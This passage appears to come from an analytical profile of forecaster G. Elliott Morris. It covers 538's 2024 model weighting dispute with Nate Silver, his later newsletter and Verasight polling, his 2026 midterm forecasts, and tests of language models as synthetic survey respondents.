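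| Wisconsin | Trump +2.7 | Biden +0.2 | Biden +1.3 |
| Pennsylvania | Trump +3.9 | Biden +1.0 | Trump +0.3 |

The national forecast effectively gave the fundamentals about 85% of the weight. Yet the charts showed a wider range of error for the fundamentals, from about Trump +20 to Biden +30, than for the polls, so weighting by precision should have favoured the polls. The Wisconsin forecast was even stranger, because Biden did better in the combined forecast than in either the polls or the fundamentals alone. Silver suspected the model might contain a coding error.

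Links between states could produce the Wisconsin result without one. A commenter on Gelman's blog, who had no access to the model, suggested that it took the national margin mostly from the fundamentals but each state's lean mostly from the polls. Wisconsin was 3.2 points more Republican than the country in the fundamentals but only 0.9 points in the polls. If Biden led nationally by 2.1 points and Wisconsin was 1.2 points more Republican than the country, he would lead there by 0.9, more than in either the fundamentals or the polls.

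Silver also thought the model allowed for too much movement before November. It gave Biden a 14% chance of winning the popular vote by at least 10 points, compared with 1.4% in Silver's model. He argued that polls since 1948 were a poor guide because few voters now change their minds, and that sparse state polls make opinion look more volatile than it is. Gelman considered this the central issue in *My comments on Nate Silver's comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast* (2024), writing that Morris's model allowed for swings like the one in 1988, when George H. W. Bush overtook Michael Dukakis, and that the other models mostly did not.

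Morris had anticipated this objection at the launch. He wrote that recent elections had been less volatile but that "we can't assume 2024 will be the same". In July ABC would not let anyone speak to Tani on the record, though Morris was defending the model on X. An unnamed source approved by the network said that 538 treated early polls with more scepticism than its rivals, and that this version had performed best when tested on past elections. Morris was less optimistic than Biden's allies, writing on July 11 that "even the bull case for Biden is pretty bearish".

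Morris and Silver had in effect swapped positions since 2020, when Silver's forecast ranges were wider than Morris's. Gelman noted that Silver's 95% range for Florida in August 2020 had spanned 32 points, close to the 35-point range for Pennsylvania that Silver was now criticising. Gelman wondered whether running FiveThirtyEight makes a forecaster cautious. That is only a guess, and Silver could reasonably expect less movement in a rematch between two familiar candidates.

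### The suspension and the revised model

538 took its forecast offline after Biden withdrew on July 21. Its Harris–Trump averages used only polls conducted entirely after that date, so it needed new ones. MNI's *Relaunched Economist Forecast Model Shows Presidential Race A Toss Up* (2024) reported that 538 was waiting for more polls from swing states. The forecast returned on August 23 and gave Harris a 58% chance of winning.

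Polling may not explain the whole delay. Unnamed network sources said in Semafor's *538's model mystery* (2024) that the model had been largely ready for several weeks, but that ABC had stopped staff from saying much about the changes. Silver and Nate Cohn of The New York Times criticised the lack of explanation. 538 described the new method at the relaunch, but Morris explained what had gone wrong with the old one later, on August 28, in *How 538 is adjusting our election model for Harris versus Trump* (2024).

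Morris conceded that the July forecast had relied on the fundamentals more than he intended. In Pennsylvania, the polls should have received 74% of the weight, which would have put Trump ahead by 2.6 points, but the model had him ahead by only 0.3. A weighted average of the polls and fundamentals gives a 0.3-point lead only if the polls receive about 27% of the weight, almost exactly the reverse of the intended split.

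The problem came from how the model simulated changes in the polls before November. It estimated linked changes for three parties in 56 places at once (the states, the District of Columbia and five congressional districts). Morris wanted the simulated changes to pull the polls slightly toward the fundamentals. But the model had little other information about how opinion would move, and it also based the links between states on the fundamentals. This made simulations that agreed with the fundamentals easier to generate than ones that agreed with the polls, so the pull became much stronger than he intended.

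Morris said the model was "technically working as designed", and nobody published evidence of the coding error that Silver had suspected. The July forecast was still flawed, because a model can work as designed and still weight evidence wrongly. Silver was right about the main fault, which the earlier tests had not revealed. He had warned that such tests often miss problems.

The new version ran separate polls and fundamentals forecasts, with 10,000 simulations each, then drew a share of its final simulations from each set, a method statisticians call stacking. The polls' share was 73% at the relaunch and 81% five days later, and it was due to reach 98.5% on election day. Morris also removed the incumbency bonus and reduced the effect of the economy and presidential approval, because Biden was no longer running.

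Stacking made the weights visible, but it also made the forecast less certain. Morris's Pennsylvania figures imply an error of about 9 points for the polls and 15 for the fundamentals. Precision weighting treats them as two measurements of the same thing and gives a combined error of 7.7 points, smaller than either. If 74% of the simulations come from the polls forecast and 26% from the fundamentals, the combined error is

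√(0.74 × 9² + 0.26 × 15² + 0.74 × 0.26 × 4.9²) ≈ 11 points,

where 4.9 is the gap between the two predictions. Morris accepted this cost because he could now tell readers exactly how much the fundamentals counted.

Morris did not change his position on volatility, and 538's August methodology still used elections since 1948 to estimate how much the polls would move. The estimate mattered less each week because less time remained for opinion to change.

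In tests on the elections from 2000 to 2020, candidates given a 70% chance of winning a state won 74% of the time, and those given 30% won 22% of the time. The average squared error of the probabilities was 0.033, compared with 0.25 for always guessing 50%. Safe states make a low error easy to achieve, and Morris acknowledged that the tests benefited from hindsight. This time he also ran the model for every day of the 2024 campaign so far, to check that it moved when the polls did.

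### The 2024 results

538's final forecasts were close to even for the presidency and the House, and gave Republicans about a 90% chance of winning the Senate. Trump beat Harris by 312 electoral votes to 226, and Republicans kept the House by 220 seats to 215 and took the Senate with 53 of its 100 seats.

The presidential and House results both fit a forecast of a close race. The presidential race was closer than the electoral vote suggests. Harris lost Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by 1.7, 1.4 and 0.9 points, and would have won the election if she had carried all three. A uniform shift of less than 2 points in the margin would have changed the winner, and 538 expected state polling averages to miss by about 4. The House was even closer, with Democrats three seats short of a majority.

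These results do little to show that the model was good. A 50% forecast gets the same squared error, 0.25, whoever wins. Giving Trump a 60% chance would have lowered the error to 0.16, and giving Harris 60% would have raised it to 0.36, but one election is not enough to judge either forecaster. The presidential and House races were not separate tests, because the same polling error could affect both. The Senate forecast was bolder and correct, but a 90% favourite usually wins. Morris's post-election article was headlined *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump*.

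The July forecast cannot be judged against an election result because Biden withdrew from the race. The case against it is based on its weights and Morris's decision to replace them.

### The closure of 538

ABC closed 538 on March 5, 2025, and laid off all of its roughly 15 employees. The site had employed 35 people when Silver announced his departure two years earlier. The closure was part of wider cuts at ABC News, which also moved the programmes "Nightline" and "20/20" into a single unit, Poynter reported.

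In May 2026 ABC cut off access to 538's archive of thousands of articles and redirected their addresses to its politics page. The site's data section remained accessible, and the "Good Morning America" website still carried some articles, including Morris's explanations of the 2024 model. By then he had moved his polling averages to FiftyPlusOne, which he launched in October 2025.

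## The Strength In Numbers newsletter and its polls

Morris launched the *Strength In Numbers* newsletter in May 2025, two months after ABC closed 538, and hoped to build it into a successor to the site. The same month he began a monthly poll with Verasight, a survey firm founded by academic researchers. FiftyPlusOne launched in October. He also has his own polling company, Wave Polling and Research, which sells political data to professional subscribers and uses MRP to track opinion each month.

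### The business

Morris wrote in *Notes on building an independent media and polling ecosystem in 2026* that the newsletter had more than 72,000 readers by September 2026, up from about 7,000 a little over a year earlier. He credits the growth partly to original data. He argues that commentators who write mainly about elections have to turn to other subjects afterwards, while a monthly poll gives readers something new all year.

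Morris contrasted his growth with a 27% fall in paid subscriptions that Silver had reported at the end of 2025. The comparison favors Morris because Silver's fall came in the year after a presidential election, while Morris measured his growth as a midterm approached. The 72,000 also includes people who don't pay. Morris said that paid memberships had risen every month, though more slowly, and that his revenue growth came mostly around elections. His paid memberships in 2027, a year without a national election, would be a better test of his business model.

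Morris also thinks readers become attached to people more easily than to brands, and that they want coverage that is "factual, but not both-sides". He believes a few thousand committed supporters can sustain a small team without the mass advertising that makes television networks cautious. In *The future of media belongs to the Sickos* (December 2026), he and his podcast co-host, David Nir, challenged claims that newsletters had peaked.

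### Inside a Verasight poll

Verasight draws Morris's samples from its online panel, a pool of people who have agreed to take surveys. Ten of his polls between May 2025 and March 2026 produced about 15,000 interviews, or roughly 1,500 each, according to Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*

In June 2025, for example, Verasight interviewed 1,500 adults and recorded traits useful for weighting, including race, age, education and party. A simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Weighting increases the margin somewhat, and the margin doesn't account for any differences between people who join survey panels and people who don't. Morris advises doubling the stated margin, which would give about 5 points.

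One question, which Morris (2025) reproduced in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, was about a proposal to limit the zoning rules that cities use to block dense housing. He told respondents that the change would allow more homes but take some control away from local communities. In response, 43% favored keeping the rules, 28% favored limiting them and 29% said they didn't know. The 15-point gap is much larger than its sampling margin of about 4 points. Respondents could say they had no view, and nearly a third did, which partly answers Earle's complaint that pollsters manufacture opinion.

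Support might still have been higher if Morris had not mentioned local control. A pollster can measure such effects by randomly giving respondents different versions of a question, so that any difference larger than chance would produce comes from the wording. Morris wrote in *Big survey results drop tomorrow* (2026) that he runs many of these experiments. One suggested that Republicans were vulnerable on more extreme deportations.

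Polls on immigration can describe very different policies. In May 2025 Morris asked about deporting all undocumented immigrants, regardless of how long they had lived in the country or whether they had committed other crimes. *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025) used a question that offered a choice between deporting most undocumented immigrants and giving most of them a path to legal status. People could answer the two questions differently without having changed their minds.

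### Open politics and trust

Morris is open about his political views. He wrote in September 2026 that he was not afraid to "call out right-wing partisan bullshit and attacks on democracy". In *Democrats win U.S. House, Senate in biggest incumbent-party defeat since Watergate* (2026), he wrote that critics had accused him of partisan bias and "resistance maximalism" and called his methods "sloppy".

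A pollster's politics can affect results through the choice and wording of questions. Morris asked whether the military operation in Iran was a good or bad use of taxpayer dollars, which draws attention to its cost. In a May 2025 budget question, one option combined Trump's tax cuts with lower social spending, while another combined higher taxes on corporations and the rich with protecting that spending and paying down the deficit. A conservative pollster would probably have worded both questions differently. But Morris's questions on Trump's approval and the congressional vote are conventional.

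In 2023 Morris asked Rasmussen whether friendly media outlets suggested its poll questions. He now accepts suggestions from his own subscribers, many of whom presumably share his politics. He does so openly, and the archive *Strength In Numbers/Verasight Poll Releases* includes each month's results with margins of error and notes on method, so sceptical readers can check his wording. Only premium subscribers and reporters who ask get the full breakdowns by group. The congressional vote question was tested by the November 2026 election, but the 43% figure for zoning can't be checked against any election result.

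### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. The table compares Morris's final estimates with the results he reported over the next two days, while counting continued.

| | Final estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National House vote (Verasight poll, likely voters) | Democrats +12 | Democrats +13 to +14 |
| Democratic House seats (FiftyPlusOne median) | About 240 | 255 to 260 |
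| Democratic Senate seats (FiftyPlusOne median) | 53 | At least 55 |
| Chance of a Democratic House | 98% | Democrats won |
| Chance of a Democratic Senate | 79% | Democrats won |

Morris calculated that the poll had tied for most accurate among national polls of likely voters released in the last three weeks. A poll of 1,500 people has a margin of error of about 5 points on the lead from sampling alone, so coming within 2 points also took some luck. The charge of partisan bias looks weaker after this result, because the poll slightly understated the Democrats' lead and Republican firms understated it by much more. But Morris had also said that his poll showed the Democratic advantage earlier than others did. That could reflect a better method or a house effect that happened to suit the year, and one election isn't enough to tell which.

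The seat forecasts were less accurate. On November 4 Morris put the House miss at about 10 seats, but by the next day the projected Democratic total had risen, increasing the miss to 15 to 20 seats. On election morning he had described two Senate scenarios, which Political Wire quoted in *The Final Forecasts* (2026). Democrats would win 54 seats if the polls erred as they had in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, and 50 if they erred as they had in recent presidential years. Democrats did slightly better than in either scenario, though Morris said the result fell within the model's full range.

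He had shown how he weighs new polls that September, in *How to update your beliefs with new polling data* (2026). Thirteen independent polls of competitive districts showed an average swing to Democrats of 11.7 points since 2024, with a standard error of 2.2. A new Cook Political Report survey showed a swing of only 6.8, and Morris gave it a standard error of 4.5. Weighting each by its precision, as in the 538 example, gives

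(11.7/2.2² + 6.8/4.5²) / (1/2.2² + 1/4.5²) ≈ 10.8 points,

with a standard error of 2.0. Republicans had won the national House vote by 2.3 points in 2024, so by the rough conversion Morris used for Cook's poll, this implied a Democratic lead of about 8.5. The eventual lead was around 5 points larger. Opinion may have moved in the last seven weeks, but Morris had also left out errors common to all the polls to keep the example simple. Including them would have widened the range considerably.

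Morris's forecast for control of Congress was fairly typical, though he wrote after the election that he had often felt alone on a "predictive island". *US midterms 2026* (Fisher, 2026) reported on election day that poll-based forecasts and betting markets showed a Democratic House as nearly certain and leaned toward a Democratic Senate. Silver gave Democrats a 96% chance of winning the House and an 82% chance of winning the Senate. The Economist was an exception, giving each party about an even chance of winning the Senate.

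In *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (2026), Morris graded eight forecasters and the betting markets on six measures and placed his own site second overall, behind Silver. FiftyPlusOne had the best squared-error score for control of the House, 0.0003 against Silver's 0.0016, but that only means it gave a slightly higher probability to one event that happened. Morris acknowledged that small modelling choices could have changed the ranking.

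He put more emphasis on another result, that FiftyPlusOne had beaten the betting site Kalshi on all 95 days from August 1 in forecasting control of each chamber. Those days were not separate tests, because Democrats won both chambers and the forecast that gave them the higher chance scored better each day, which was always FiftyPlusOne's. The scores for individual races are more informative, and in House races the markets had a slight edge for much of the summer.

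### AI and data centers

Morris's newsletter mixes his own polls with other people's, so a figure in it is not necessarily his. The subtitle of his roundup for September 20, 2026 included the claim that "just 11% of Americans want an AI data center built in their town", but credited no pollster. The roundup collects data published during the previous week, and Morris received the September Verasight results the day after it, so the 11% did not come from that poll. The polling group Navigator Research had released a survey on the subject three days before the roundup, which Boudreau (2026) described in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*. That survey may be the source, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

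Other polls also found that most people didn't want a data center nearby:

- Gallup found seven in ten Americans opposed to one in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, as Jones (2026) reported in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*.
- The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 adult citizens between June 16 and July 19 and found 61% opposed, up 12 points in four months.
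- YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) covered August 28 to 31.

The 11% is consistent with these results, but it doesn't mean that 89% were opposed, since people can be indifferent or unsure.

In June 2026, Verasight released a survey under its own name rather than as a *Strength In Numbers* poll, with 1,000 respondents and a margin of error of 3.2 points. When asked what would be on their minds if someone proposed a data center nearby, 58.8% chose higher energy or water prices and 27.1% chose jobs, according to *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026). Morris and his co-authors reused 16 questions from his monthly polls in their 2026 study of AI respondents, but none of those questions was about AI.

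People can oppose a local project without basing their vote for Congress on it. In the Navigator survey, 16% named AI as a policy priority, more than twice the share in December but far below the shares that named the cost of living and jobs. Morris attributed the midterm result to a backlash against the president, an explanation that does not depend on AI, and cited his finding that 58% of adults wanted a Congress that would check Trump while 25% wanted one that would help him. Data centers could still have decided votes in towns with a proposed site, but national polls are poorly suited to detect this.

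### Testing synthetic respondents

Morris has written at greater length about AI as a possible replacement for poll respondents. Synthetic respondents are survey answers that a language model generates. They are attractive because he estimates that only 0.5% to 2% of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. Verasight sells surveys of real people, and Morris has built much of his newsletter on those surveys, so both had a commercial reason to want the technology to fail.

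For the first test, in August 2025, Morris used the 1,500 people in the June poll. He wrote a short description of each person's age, sex, race, education, income, location, ideology and party. He then told a model to adopt that persona and choose the most likely answer to a question. Futurism lists six OpenAI models in the test: GPT-4.1, its mini and nano versions, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini.

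Average errors ranged from 4 to 23 points, depending on the model. The most accurate model, GPT-4o mini, put Trump's approval at 39% and disapproval at 60%, compared with 42% and 55% among the real respondents. It did worse on subgroups, with an average error of about 8 points. It estimated that 85% of Black respondents disapproved of Trump, but the actual figure was 70%. The error reached 30 points for Pacific Islanders, though a sample of 1,500 includes so few of them that a couple of wrong answers could produce a gap that large.

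Errors for individuals partly cancelled out in the totals. The model assigned approval of Trump to about a fifth of the people who disapproved of him. The zoning question was too new for the model to have learned much about it, and the model reversed the result, giving 59% for limiting local rules and 41% for keeping them. No synthetic respondent answered "don't know". Morris called the results "unusable for serious analysis" in a summary quoted by FlowingData (2025).

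Newer models and more information did not reliably reduce the error. In September 2025, Morris and colleagues used GPT-5 and added each person's voting history and opinion of Trump's tariffs. The version that came closest on the congressional vote, within a point, was the worst on Trump's approval and missed on immigration by 11.3 points. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) compared GPT-5.2's answers to 52 questions with those of 2,000 real adults. The average error was 14.5 points overall, 12.1 on politics and 23.4 on health care. The model did best on questions where partisanship predicts the answer and worst on those about personal experience, such as whether someone had received inadequate medical care.

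In June 2026 Morris and colleagues tried to build the strongest version of the method they could:

1. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from Census Bureau survey records, which include age, race, education, income and location.
2. They predicted each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, financial situation and news habits, using statistical models fitted to the 15,000 interviews from Morris's polls.
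3. They gave GPT-5.4 each profile and asked how likely that person was to choose each answer to 16 questions.
4. They weighted the simulated people to match the census and the political make-up of the real samples.

The average error fell to 6.6 points. It was 1.8 points on the congressional vote and 2.1 on Trump's approval, close to the difference between two real polls of 1,000 people, but 12.8 on how much people had heard about the American strike on Venezuela, which happened after the model was trained. The average error was larger within parties, at 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, because the model made both groups too evenly divided.

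Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 lowered the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. A larger sample doesn't remove bias, including the bias from nonresponse in an ordinary poll. On an evenly split question, a method with a 6-point bias has a typical error of √(6² + 1.6²), or 6.2 points, with 1,000 respondents and √(6² + 0.7²), or 6.0 points, with 5,000.

Morris and his co-authors concluded that synthetic samples are "predictions, not measurements of public opinion". They acknowledge that MRP, which Morris sells through Wave, also produces predictions. But an MRP model is fitted to new answers to the question it is estimating, while a language model predicts those answers from its training data.

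Their commercial interest isn't enough reason to dismiss the results. They published their prompts, and in the last study they reported both the method's successes and failures. But in every test they treated Verasight's own polls as the truth, so some of the measured error could come from the polls. The 2026 midterm supports those polls only on the congressional vote, where the synthetic sample also did well.

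Academic researchers outside Verasight have found similar weaknesses. Language models rely heavily on partisan stereotypes, do poorly on small groups and can change their answers when a prompt is reworded. But in other research, models have matched people's answers to questions about trust more than 90% of the time, and statistical corrections have cut their errors by more than half on several tasks.

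The strongest case for the method comes from giving models much more information about real people. Joon Sung Park and colleagues conducted two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 Americans and had a model answer questions as each of them. Morris and his co-authors accept that this improved answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running academic poll, but found no significant improvement on personality questions or economic games. Researchers could use such interviews to ask the simulations many more questions at little cost. They would still have to recruit the people first, and the model would have no information about what those people thought of later events.
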